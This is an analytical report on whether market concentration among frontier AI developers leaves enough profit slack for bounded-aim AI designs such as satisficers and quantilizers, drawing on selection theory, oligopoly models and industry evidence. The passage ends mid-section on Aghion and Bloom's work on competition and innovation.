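# Market concentration among frontier AI developers and the room it leaves for AI designs with limited aims

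## Slack, selection and AI systems with limited aims

A frontier developer is a company whose best AI model is among the few most capable in the world at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples in 2026. There are few such companies, largely because training a frontier model has an enormous fixed cost, which the developer pays in full however many customers it wins. Economists call a market an oligopoly when a few firms supply it and each must take account of what the others do. They have long argued that firms sheltered from strong competition can survive without maximizing profit.

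That argument may apply to AI safety. Under some proposals for safer AI, a developer would sell a system designed to do less than it could, and some customers might then go elsewhere. One view is that the market is concentrated enough for developers to accept that loss. Another is that two or three serious rivals are enough to prevent them from accepting it. A third is that the number of leading companies hardly matters, because the competitive pressure comes from fast followers, which match the leaders' abilities some months later at much lower cost, and from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

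### Bounded-aim designs

A bounded-aim design is an AI system built to reach a set level of success, or to act within fixed limits, instead of pushing an objective as far as it can. The worry behind such designs is that any objective people specify only approximates what they want, and the approximation tends to be worst at the extremes. An AI system told to increase an online shop's sales can raise them considerably by writing clearer product pages, but reaching the highest possible sales would probably involve deceiving customers.

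A *satisficer* stops searching when it finds an option that is good enough. The term comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who applied it to people and organizations. Suppose the shop's system scores its own drafts of a product page from 0 to 100 and hands over the first one that reaches 80. If the scores are spread evenly across the scale, the pages it hands over will average 90, while a system that wrote a thousand drafts and kept the best would get very close to 100. The buyer loses the difference. The safety gain is also less reliable than it looks, because the system would accept a deceptive page that scores 85 as readily as an honest one.

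The *quantilizer*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, deals with that weakness by sampling. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action that an ordinary, reasonably trusted source, such as a competent human copywriter, would take. The system ranks those actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top share *q*. With *q* = 0.1 it draws from the best tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the copywriter, and the expected harm is at most ten times the copywriter's. On the same even scale, its pages average 95. A smaller *q* raises the average score but loosens the limit on expected harm in proportion. With *q* = 0.01, the pages average 99.5 and the limit is a hundred times the copywriter's expected harm.

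Other designs limit the agent's task, time or budget rather than its search. A company might give a coding agent one failing test to repair in one code repository, with two hours and 50 dollars of computing to do it. If the fault is in a library outside that repository, the agent stops and reports back. The buyer notices no loss on most jobs, but on a few the buyer gets a report instead of a repair and has to pay an engineer to finish.

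Losses also vary a lot between buyers. A firm that wants competent routine letters may never notice a satisficer's threshold, whereas a trading firm may care about little except the last few points of performance. Some buyers will even prefer the limit. A hospital, for example, could reasonably pay extra for an agent that cannot stray from its task. Competition is a problem only for limits that leave a developer's customers somewhat worse off, by their own standards, than an unrestricted product would.

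### The market selection argument

The pessimistic case about such limits rests on selection, the process by which firms or designs that do worse in the market lose customers and money and are eventually driven out. The classic statement of selection in economics, Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), is more permissive than its reputation. Alchian began by arguing that "maximize profit" does not tell a manager what to do when the future is uncertain. Each action has a range of possible outcomes, and these ranges overlap. One action may have both a higher average profit and a greater chance of ruin than another, in which case there is no fact about which one maximizes profit.

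Alchian thought economists could still predict a good deal without knowing what managers intended, because the market sorts firms by their results. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has filling stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be. He also considered what happens when wages rise. Even if every businessman said on a questionnaire that he does not adjust his workforce, the average firm would end up using less labour relative to capital, because firms that happened to use less would have lower costs and be more likely to survive. By the same reasoning, bounded-aim AI designs could become rare without any developer deciding against them.

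But Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," and he measured success against a firm's actual competitors, not a perfect one. The best firm in a market can succeed even if every firm in it is inefficient. A developer with a limited product therefore only needs to cover its costs while competing with its actual rivals, and how hard that is depends on who they are and what they sell.

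Milton Friedman made a much stronger claim than Alchian in his 1953 essay on the methodology of economics. He argued that whether business behaviour comes from habit, chance or anything else, firms whose behaviour happens to fit the maximization of returns will prosper and expand, while the rest will lose resources and can last only through "the addition of resources from outside". He concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximized returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, draws the contrast fairly: Alchian claimed only that selection leads to relatively superior outcomes, while Friedman needed it to lead to the optimum.

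Two qualifications in this early literature bear on frontier AI. Stephen Enke, writing in 1951 between Alchian and Friedman, argued that only firms at or near the optimum would survive, but only in the long run and only if they competed actively with one another, as opposed to being "a number of isolated monopolies" (quoted in Tokumaru, *Innovation and Organization*, a history of the debate). The strong version of the selection argument therefore included a condition about market concentration from the start. Friedman made an exception for firms that receive resources from outside. This describes frontier developers, which have lived partly on investors' money for years and can run a loss-making design for as long as someone is willing to pay for it.

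### Winter's objections

The economist Sidney Winter criticized the argument that selection leaves only maximizers, but he also took it more seriously than most of those who relied on it. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, Winter (1964) built a model to find out when selection would have this result, and found that it would do so only under very strict conditions. In *Competition and Selection*, Winter (1987) described the argument's usual role in economics as that of a "crutch" for theories built on optimization and equilibrium.

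His central distinction is between a firm's rule of action and the action it takes. A rule might be "add 20 per cent to average cost", and the action is the price that results this month. Selection works only if firms follow stable rules, since a firm that behaved differently every day would have no lasting trait to reward or punish. But profits depend on actions. As Tokumaru sets out the model, firms with positive profits reinvest and grow, firms with losses shrink, and the industry settles when every remaining firm earns exactly zero profit. At that point the profit-maximizing rule can coexist with other rules that happen to produce the same action under current conditions. Only a large change in conditions could drive the non-maximizers out, and it would have to last long enough to do so.

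A satisficer and a maximizer that do equally good work on the tasks customers bring today are commercially equivalent. The satisficer's limit becomes a disadvantage when tasks get harder or more open-ended and customers begin to care about results above its threshold. A limit can therefore seem commercially harmless for years and then quite suddenly put a design at a large disadvantage. Because AI changes so fast, a limited design's past survival is weak evidence that it will remain competitive.

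Winter had other reasons for doubt. A less viable type of firm can dominate an industry if enough firms of that type keep entering it. Also, when the firms that happen to take the best action expand, they bid up the price of their inputs, and they may no longer be the most profitable firms at the new prices. Edith Penrose had made a similar point against Alchian in 1952. Firms act on their environment to reduce uncertainty, so anyone who wants to predict which firms will survive has to predict all the reactions too. A developer that lobbies for a rule imposing its own limits on every competitor would be an example.

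Later models further weakened the case for maximizing profit. Tokumaru reports a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt in which profit-maximizing firms earned the most but survived less well than firms that followed adaptive rules. The profit-maximizing firms had built themselves to almost exactly the right size, so they had no margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found a further exception that applies to firms with market power. Such a firm can outlast its profit-maximizing competitors by departing from profit maximization in a way that hurts them more than itself, which Schaffer calls "spiteful" behaviour. This result gives no reason to expect restraint, because a developer that sells below cost to weaken its rivals fits the description much better than one that sells a deliberately limited product.

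All of this is consistent with selection being real. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter 1971) compared the orthodox analysis of a competitive industry with a selection model whose firms satisfice, meaning that they keep a decision rule while it is profitable and look for a new one when it stops being so. Roughly, such an industry can still reach the textbook outcome, provided that some firms keep trying new things. *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Winter's later book with Richard Nelson, kept the tendency of the most profitable firms to drive others out of business but dropped the assumption that the industry is ever at rest. Winter's work shows that "only maximizers survive" does not follow directly from "there is competition". Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, remarked that Winter's critique is much less well known than the essay it criticizes,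 which may explain why this inference is still so common.

### Organizational slack

Firms that can survive without maximizing profit have room for what Richard Cyert and James March called *organizational slack* in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They treated a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom stays only while the firm gives them enough to make staying worthwhile. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond the payments that hold the coalition together. More loosely, it is the resources or profit that a firm does not need for survival and can spend on other aims.

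Slack usually already benefits someone rather than sitting unspent. Cyert and March found it in dividends higher than shareholders would insist on, wages higher than needed to keep staff, prices lower than customers would pay, and departments that had grown because nobody stopped them. A developer that wants to use slack for an AI design with limited aims has to take it from these people or claim it before they do, and a safety team will be one of many groups competing for it.

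Slack also lets organizations survive shocks, because it builds up in good years and the firm can draw on it in bad ones. Witt's maximizers lacked this reserve. But a design funded from slack is most at risk when money is short. A developer could sincerely adopt a costly limit in a boom and drop it in the first bad year.

### Eliminating firms and frightening managers

Competition can remove a bounded-aim design by driving the company that sells it out of business, or by scaring the company's managers into selling something else. The literature on selection is mostly about the first route, which is slow. Oliver Williamson, who used the selection argument to explain how firms organize themselves, thought it most plausible over intervals of five to ten years. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews models in which competition among organizations takes a very long time to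 settle, and in which a stronger strategy may never displace a weaker one that became established early. It also describes William Barnett's work on large organizations, whose institutional advantages protect them, so that they fail less often even when they compete poorly.

All of that favours a large developer with a limited product. Survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the scores are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing by luck alone. It is therefore hard to interpret survival without knowing how many started. With only a handful of frontier developers, the survival or failure of one of them is very weak evidence about whether its product design was the reason.

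Managers who see customers leave or a rival's sales jump change course out of fear, long before their company is in danger. Alchian wrote that under uncertainty, firms copy whatever the visible successes have in common, because they have no better guide and because a departure from custom is hard to excuse if it fails. If the fastest-growing developer sells unrestricted agents, its rivals may drop their own restrictions without learning whether those restrictions had hurt their business. Copying can sometimes help designs with limited aims, too. Winter later pointed out that firms copy a successful firm's mistakes along with its strengths, so such a design could spread because the company that used it was doing well for other reasons.

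So the strength of selection, meaning how much market share a given disadvantage costs and how quickly, can be quite different for companies and for designs. A developer can withdraw a limited product in an afternoon and carry on trading for decades. In a concentrated market this seems the likelier way for a limit to disappear, and it turns on what managers believe about their position as well as on the position itself. They may give up a limit they could have afforded. They may also keep one they cannot afford until the accounts catch up with them. (How far managers in sheltered firms really use their freedom is something economists have studied in other industries.)

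### How large a loss a developer can impose

The condition below, an illustration made for this report, puts the three views about frontier AI on one scale. Its numbers are invented and don't estimate anything about real companies. *Room* means the most value a developer's design limit can take away from buyers while the developer still keeps them and covers its costs.

Take one buyer, who pays a developer for a product and could move to a rival. All quantities are in money, per buyer:

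- *V* is what the developer's unrestricted product is worth to the buyer, and *V′* is what the rival's product is worth.
- *p* and *p′* are the two prices.
- *d* is the value the buyer loses through the design limit.
- *s* is the switching cost, meaning what it costs the buyer in money, time and risk to change supplier.

The buyer gets *V − d − p* by staying and *V′ − p′ − s* by leaving, and therefore stays if

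*V − d − p ≥ V′ − p′ − s*.

Rearranging gives the largest loss the buyer will put up with at a given price:

*d ≤ (V − V′) + (p′ − p) + s*.

A lower price makes a larger loss bearable, but the developer cannot cut its price for ever. It has to charge at least *k*, the cost of serving the buyer, plus *f*, the buyer's share of fixed cost such as training. Setting *p = k + f* gives the room:

***d*(max) = (*V − V′*) + (*p′ − k − f*) + *s***.

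Now suppose the developer's product is worth 100, with a serving cost of 8, a fixed-cost share of 7 and a switching cost of 5. Its lowest sustainable price is 15.

| Rival | *V − V′* | *p′ − k − f* | *s* | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier developer, worth 95 at price 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Open-weight model, worth 90 at price 9 | 10 | −6 | 5 | 9 |
| Open-weight model, worth 100 at price 9 | 0 | −6 | 5 | −1 |

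The table also applies to the designs described earlier if we treat a page's score as its value to the buyer. The quantilizer that samples from the best tenth reduces that value by about 5, and the satisficer with a threshold of 80 reduces it by about 10. Against the frontier rival, the developer has enough slack for either design. Against the weaker open-weight model, it has enough for the quantilizer but slightly too little for the satisficer. If the open-weight model is as good as its own, it has no slack for any limit.

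A developer's room for limited aims is the same as its slack. When competing with the frontier rival, the developer could charge up to 30 for an unrestricted product before the buyer left. Its costs are 15, so it could make a profit of up to 15. A developer that uses all of its room gives up all of that profit and has no margin left to absorb a bad year.

A developer with a negative figure can still keep operating for a time. In the last row, the buyer would pay up to 14 for the unrestricted product, which covers the serving cost of 8 and leaves 6 towards a fixed-cost share of 7. The developer has already paid for training, so it does better to keep selling than to stop. The shortfall becomes a problem when the developer has to pay for its next model, and investors may or may not be willing to cover it.

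The fixed-cost share depends on the number of buyers. If half of them leave, *f* doubles to 14, and the room against the frontier rival drops from 15 to 8. This could lead more to leave, because buyers lose different amounts from the same limit. Those who lose most leave first, which raises the cost per remaining buyer, so the developer has to raise its price and more buyers leave. A limit that looks affordable for the average buyer may therefore stop being so once the most demanding buyers have left.

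Rivals can enlarge a developer's room as well as shrink it. If the frontier rival adopts a limit that reduces its product's value to buyers by 5, *V′* falls from 95 to 90 and the first developer's room rises from 15 to 20. If both adopt limits that reduce value equally, the limits give buyers no reason to switch. This is like Alchian's race in which everyone loafs, and it lasts only until a developer with a better offer enters the market.

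Those who think concentration leaves room rely mainly on *p′ − k − f*. A few companies with huge training costs to recover have good reason to keep prices well above the cost of serving a customer, and *s* adds to the room once customers have built their work around one supplier. Those who think a few rivals are enough to remove the room rely on *V − V′*, because rivals can keep prices up and still compete fiercely on ability. For example, at an unchanged price of 20, a frontier rival whose product is worth 110 leaves a room of zero. The argument from fast followers and open-weight models depends on how low *p′* can go. Whoever serves an open-weight model need not recover someone else's training costs, so *p′* can settle below *k + f* and stay there. The leaders are then left with their switching costs and whatever *V − V′* they can maintain, which depends on the lag, the time a follower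 takes to reach a level of ability the leader already has.

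## The view that concentration leaves room for limited designs

The optimistic case about limited AI designs has four steps:

1. Entering the market for leading AI models costs so much that only a few developers will ever compete in it.
2. Because they are few and their products differ, they can charge more than it costs to serve their customers.
3. The margin gives them money for aims other than profit.
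4. A design limit that makes a product somewhat worse for its buyers is one such aim.

The first three steps are ordinary industrial economics, though they are less secure for AI than they look. The fourth is supported by much less evidence.

### Why frontier developers may stay few

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024) begin with the economies of scale and scope in AI models. Training has a high fixed cost and answering a query costs little, so the average cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. One trained model can also edit text, plan holidays and check computer code, so many industries share the cost of training it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of 130 million dollars for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and another that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year.

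Newcomers also struggle to get the chips, data and researchers they need. Computing depends on specialized chips, and Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, according to one estimate from early 2024. Large technology companies own much of the useful data, and 79 per cent of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs, so a latecomer cannot easily gather what the first developers took freely. Skilled researchers prefer employers with the most computing and the best colleagues, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

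Korinek and Vipra argued that rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the AI market is growing too, and they thought it unclear whether costs or the market would grow faster. They expected user inertia to protect the leading developer. They also described a feedback loop in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner. But they found network effects much weaker than in social media, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.

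The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, go further and build on Narechania's earlier argument that some machine-learning applications are natural monopolies. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. If *C* is total cost and the firms would produce quantities *Q*₁ and *Q*₂, the condition is

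*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂).

Suppose training costs 100 and each of 50 customers costs 1 to serve. A single developer can serve them all for 150, but two developers that each train a model would spend 250. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a product already in use collects new data from its customers, improves, and so attracts more of them. They conclude that in some fields, and perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models (large models that others adapt to particular tasks) will emerge for each class of application, such as text or images. They doubt that open-source models will change this, because users still need somebody's chips and data centres.

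Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that the fixed cost matters only relative to demand. They compare a speculative estimate of about $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. A market of that size can pay for several training runs. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise in virtual environments that engineers build. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) likewise argues that competition authorities have overstated the danger from control of data.

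These replies are fairly convincing against the idea that AI will end up with a single supplier. They are weaker against the argument that concentration leaves room for limited designs, which only requires suppliers to be few. A bigger reason for caution is that the forecasts have dated quickly. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. By November 2024 they counted 16 developers whose models surpassed the original GPT-4 and described competition as fierce, though they still expected concentration to come later.

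### How differentiation sustains a margin

Two sellers of identical products can undercut each other until neither makes a profit, so having few rivals doesn't guarantee a margin. Differences between the products, or differentiation, can prevent this by making some buyers prefer one even when another is cheaper. The standard model comes from Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), in which buyers live along a street with a shop at each end. In an AI market, a buyer's place on the street would stand for taste. Some programmers prefer how one developer's model writes code, some prefer the other's, and many are in between.

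Let the street have length 1, let each developer pay *c* to serve a buyer, and let *t* be the value a buyer loses by using the product at the far end of the street instead of one that fits perfectly. Developer A adopts a design limit that takes away value *d*, and developer B does not. A buyer at distance *x* from A gets *V − d − p*(A) *− tx* from A and *V − p*(B) *− t*(1 − *x*) from B. Setting these equal gives the location of the buyer who doesn't mind which to choose, and therefore A's share of the market:

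*x* = ½ + (*p*(B) − *p*(A) − *d*) / 2*t*.

If each developer sets the price that earns it most given the other's price, the result is

*p*(A) = *c* + *t* − *d*/3, *p*(B) = *c* + *t* + *d*/3, and a share for A of ½ − *d*/6*t*.

With no limit, both developers charge *c* + *t*, so their whole margin, *t*, comes from differentiation. With the limit, A's profit before fixed cost, averaged over all buyers in the market, is (*t* − *d*/3)² / (2*t*).

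The table uses invented numbers: a serving cost of 8, a fixed cost of 3.5 per buyer in the market, and a limit that costs buyers 6.

| | Strong differentiation (*t* = 20) | Weak differentiation (*t* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both developers' price without the limit | 28 | 18 |
| A's profit after fixed cost, without the limit | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| A's price with the limit | 26 | 16 |
| A's market share with the limit | 45% | 40% |
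| A's profit after fixed cost, with the limit | 4.6 | −0.3 |
| Largest limit A can afford | 24.5 | 4.9 |

When differentiation is strong, A still makes a profit with its limit. When differentiation is half as strong, the same limit leads to a loss, and the largest limit A can afford falls by four fifths. In both cases, A has become less of a threat, so B's best response is to raise its price by 2 and earn more from the buyers who prefer B anyway, which helps A.

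It is hard to know how strong differentiation is among real AI models. Korinek and Vipra used ratings from a public leaderboard, where people compare two models' responses to the same request. In November 2024 the top-ranked OpenAI model had about a 55 per cent chance of beating Google's and a 58 per cent chance of beating the fourth-ranked model, from Anthropic. They concluded that the models were close substitutes. Near-even votes do suggest similar average quality, but they could also occur if people had strong and opposite tastes. In the table, for example, the two unlimited developers each get half the buyers whether *t* is 20 or 10. Evidence about how many customers leave after a price rise would be more useful.

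Hotelling himself expected sellers to move towards the middle of the street, and complained that the same tendency made cider too homogeneous and Methodist and Presbyterian churches too alike. Later economists found an error in his proof, and whether sellers converge depends on the details of the model. But if AI developers keep copying each other's best features, *t* will fall and much of the room for limited designs will disappear.

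The margin also has to pay for training, so a high margin does not by itself mean slack. Steven Salop's *Monopolistic Competition with Outside Goods* (1979) places firms around a circle instead of along Hotelling's street and lets them enter until one more would lose money. In that model, *n* evenly spaced firms might each earn 160/*n*² before fixed cost, which is 40 for each of two firms and about 18 for each of three. With a fixed cost of 20, two firms keep 20 each, and a third stays out because it would lose money. If the fixed cost rises to 40, the same two firms charge the same prices and have nothing left over.

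Rising training costs therefore protect a developer's room for a limited design up to a point, then eliminate it. A limited design would do better in a market where something else, such as a shortage of chips or researchers, keeps newcomers out. Even then, chip makers and researchers may take most of the profit.

### What sheltered firms do with their margins

John Hicks gave the classic account of comfortable monopolists in his *Annual Survey of Economic Theory* (1935), where he wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He reasoned that profit changes little near its maximum. For example, a monopolist with no costs that can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q* earns the most, 2,500, by selling 50. If it sells 45, it earns 2,475, so missing the best quantity by 10 per cent loses only 1 per cent of the profit. A manager who dislikes the effort of getting closer gives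 up very little by not trying.

The same arithmetic favours modest design limits over demanding ones. If the monopolist sells 40 units, it loses 4 per cent of its profit, and if it sells 25, it loses 25 per cent. A developer whose product already has the most profitable amount of restriction, perhaps because business customers want some, could tighten it slightly and lose very little profit. But if the most profitable amount is none, as for developer A in the table, even a slight limit noticeably reduces profit.

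Harvey Leibenstein argued in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"* (1966) that the effect Hicks described was large. Economists had usually measured the harm from monopoly by the sales that high prices prevent, and had often found it to be well under 1 per cent of national income. Leibenstein thought that firms lost far more by getting less than they could from the same people and machines, which he called X-inefficiency. Employment contracts don't specify how hard people will work, and firms rarely know the best way to produce anything, so efficiency depends a lot on how much pressure managers feel. In one of his examples, two oil refineries in Egypt stood less than half a mile apart, and for years workers at one produced almost twice as much per head as workers at the other. Then the less productive refinery got new managers and began to improve rapidly with the same workforce.

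George Stigler objected in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that this supposed waste often gives people something they want, such as leisure, that output statistics leave out. If he was right, much of the supposed waste is slack in Cyert and March's sense, which supports the view that concentration leaves room for limited designs.

Later studies tested whether competition reduces this kind of slack. Ready-mix concrete suits such tests because it hardens in the truck, so each area has its own market, with anywhere from one plant to many. The product is also much the same everywhere, so economists can measure productivity in cubic yards instead of revenue, which market power would inflate.

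Chad Syverson's *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004) compared concrete plants across local US markets using the manufacturing censuses of 1982, 1987 and 1992. Where construction is dense, builders have more plants within reach and can switch between them more easily. Syverson found that plants in those areas were more productive on average, that the least productive plants were better than their counterparts elsewhere, and that productivity varied less from plant to plant. He attributed this to selection, in which the least productive plants close because they cannot cover their costs when customers can switch.

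The same pattern could arise if competition made managers run their plants better and nobody closed. Backus (2020), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, set out to separate the two explanations for the same industry. The census covers more than 5,000 concrete plants in each year of his sample, although Backus's supplement explains that about a third are so small that their data are mostly unusable. He used three tests:

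- If competition moves customers to better plants, the more productive plants should have a larger share of output in competitive markets.
- If competition closes bad plants, it should remove the bottom of the productivity range and leave the top much as it was. If it changes how plants are run, it can raise productivity across the range.
- Data on working plants leave out the ones that have closed. Backus modelled the decision to close and used the model to correct for this. If closures explained Syverson's pattern, the link between competition and productivity should largely disappear after the correction.

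Backus found no evidence that more competitive markets drive out more of the less productive plants or shift more customers to the productive ones. His results suggested that productivity responds directly to competition. He could not observe exactly what managers did differently, and some of the effect may come from plants specializing more when other plants are nearby.

If AI markets work like concrete markets, competition will remove costly design limits mainly by frightening managers into dropping them, and seldom by bankrupting companies. Managers who are determined to keep a limit can therefore do so for as long as the company can pay for it. They may also resist harder than concrete makers did, because a design limit can be a matter of principle in a way that idle trucks rarely are.

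*What Determines Productivity?* (James Schmitz, 2005) studies iron ore mines around the Great Lakes, which had faced no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. In the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered to deliver ore to Chicago at well below local prices. Output per worker at the US and Canadian mines had changed little for a decade, but it doubled within a few years, and output per unit of materials rose by more than half. Schmitz traced most of the gain to changes in work practices, such as relaxing rules that had led to overstaffing and kept machines idle. A sheltered industry can therefore keep a costly practice for decades, then quickly give it up when a cheaper outside supplier appears.

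For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers telephone 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and score each on 18 practices, such as tracking production, setting targets and rewarding good staff. The managers did not know they were being scored, and the interviewers did not know the firms' financial results. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son.

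### Restraint that customers dislike

Vehicle emissions testing is a closer analogy for a design limit than idle machines or bad management. A strict test protects people who breathe the air, but the driver who pays for it generally just wants to pass. An inspector who fails a dirty car therefore gives the customer a worse product, by the customer's own standards, for the sake of others.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed vehicles at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The higher pass rates alone might partly reflect differences between the places where facilities cluster. The lost customers make it more convincing that competition encourages leniency, because they show that strict inspectors risk losing business to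 nearby competitors.

Bennett and colleagues expected this problem to be worst where rules restrict price competition, since leniency is then one of the few things a facility can compete on. AI developers can set prices more freely, so one with an unpopular limit can offer a discount, as A does in the Hotelling example. But lenient testing is illegal, while most AI design limits are not required by law, so a developer risks less by dropping a limit than a facility does by testing leniently.

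Carmakers, like frontier AI developers, are large firms with high fixed costs. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' actual emissions with the strictness of the standards and the intensity of competition. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar cars available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The number of similar cars roughly measures differentiation, so the finding suggests that a large company can still be under heavy pressure if its product has close substitutes.

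Evidence from Chile supports this view less than it first appears to, because a monopoly kept vehicle inspections strict but a market with only a few inspectors did not. Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, studied markets that were already concentrated and found that misreporting began as soon as inspectors faced any competition. Giving each market to a single inspector reduced approval rates and produced large, lasting cuts in emissions, with no loss of service quality. Companies could still compete beforehand for the right to serve a market. If AI is similar, the three or four developers at the frontier may already be too many to leave room for limited designs.

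### Whether slack would become restraint

Critics of concentration in AI accept much of the argument that it leaves room for limited designs, but they see that room as a problem. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that if there are only a few foundation models, their developers will compete less on both quality and price. To buyers, a design limit they dislike is a reduction in quality. They lose the same value whether the developer was careful or lazy, so evidence that firms can be lazy when they face little competition is also evidence that they could choose careful limits. Korinek and Vipra write that competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety research, and that if AI becomes dangerous enough, society may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market.

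But firms with room for restraint don't necessarily choose it, and in most of these studies slack became waste or comfort. The iron ore mines had too many workers, and the badly managed firms set poor targets. None of the studies of concrete, iron ore or management found firms using their freedom to protect outsiders. Hicks's monopolist wants less trouble, but a bounded-aim design takes a good deal of it, because someone has to decide where the limit goes, test whether it holds, and refuse customers who ask for it to be removed. Bloom and Van Reenen's results suggest that sheltered firms are often worse at that sort of monitoring. A comfortable developer might show some restraint by releasing new models more slowly, but it might also test them less carefully.

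Emissions testing is the exception because the law already required strictness. An inspector with no competitors only had to keep doing the job as written. This suggests that weak competition can preserve an existing restraint, but it offers little support for the idea that weak competition will produce one. A developer that already sells limited systems, or has to by law, would benefit more from concentration than one whose managers would have to be persuaded to start selling them.

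Timing is also a problem. Korinek and Vipra compare AI to the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted heavy losses because each hoped to be among the few survivors and earn monopoly profits later. The more concentrated developers expect the market to become, the more they stand to gain from winning it and the less they can spare for anything else in the meantime. A safety team that asks for part of this year's margin is competing for money with the next training run, which managers may believe will decide whether the company survives.

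## The view that a few rivals are enough to remove the room

A frontier developer can lose its customers to a single rival that has a slightly better product and the computing power to serve them. People who hold this view accept that few companies will ever build the most capable models, but they deny that this frees those companies from competitive pressure.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, contains a version of this view. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The report doesn't estimate how much share the developer would lose, or how quickly. Those two quantities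 make up the strength of selection, and the number of firms in a market is a poor guide to either.

### Two sellers of the same product

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic argument in 1883. Suppose two developers sell identical models to 100 buyers, each of whom costs 8 to serve. Both charge 20, so they split the buyers and make a profit of 600 each. If one cuts its price to 19, it gets all 100 buyers and makes 1,100. The other then cuts its price to 18, and the cuts continue until both charge 8 and make no profit. Adding more sellers would make no difference, because two have already brought the price down to cost.

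If one of them adopts a design limit that makes its product worth 1 less to buyers, it would have to charge 7 to keep them, which is less than it costs to serve them. Its rival can raise its price to just under 9 and still take the whole market. Selection is as strong as it can be here, because a developer with even the smallest disadvantage loses all its customers at once.

But this example cannot describe frontier AI for long. At a price of 8, neither developer recovers any of its training costs, so both lose money even before either adopts a limit. If several developers with large training costs stay in business, either something is weakening price competition or investors are covering the losses.

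Differentiation softens price competition, as in Hotelling's street, and so does limited capacity. Suppose buyers will take *Q* units in total at a price of 100 − *Q*, and each unit of capacity costs 10 to build and nothing to run. Two sellers have each built 30 units. At a price of 40, buyers want 60 units, so both sellers are full. Cutting the price gains a seller nothing, because it has no more units to sell, and raising it to 45 reduces its sales to 25 units and its revenue from 1,200 to 1,125. The price therefore stays at 40, and each seller earns 900 after paying for its capacity.

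Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, proved that, under mild assumptions about demand, only one outcome is possible when firms first commit to quantities and then compete on price. It is the one Antoine Augustin Cournot reached in 1838 by assuming that firms choose quantities and let the market set the price. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere (1986) showed that the 1983 result depends on which buyers get the cheaper units when a seller runs out, and that competition is fiercer under other plausible assumptions.

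When capacity is limited, the number of sellers matters again, though the price falls only gradually as sellers are added. In the example, three sellers would bring the price down to 32.5 and five would bring it down to 25. A design limit also reduces a seller's profit by much less than in Bertrand's model, where the seller would lose all of it. If one of the two sellers adopts a limit that lowers the product's value to every buyer by 6, it can charge 34 and still sell all 30 units, because its rival has no spare capacity to serve its customers. Its profit falls from 900 to 720. When both next decide how much capacity to build, the limited seller chooses 26 units and the other chooses 32. Their profits are then 676 and 1,024, which leaves the limited seller with about a quarter less profit than it had before adopting the limit.

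In AI, capacity means computing power. A developer whose data centres are full cannot take over a rival's customers, however good its model is, so a shortage of chips protects limited designs while it lasts. Some limits also save computing power. The satisficer that accepts the first product page scoring 80 needs five drafts on average, compared with a thousand for the system that keeps the best.

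This protection has gaps. A rival with a few spare chips will offer them to the customers who pay most, who may also be the ones who lose most from the limit. Developers also train their next models on the same kinds of chips they use to serve today's customers. A shortage can therefore ease competition for current sales without easing competition to build the next model.

### Closely matched firms

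Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied that second kind of competition in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). They model an industry as two firms whose technology is either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 10 and the firm behind earns nothing. Two level firms earn 5 each if competition between them is gentle and 1 each if it is fierce.

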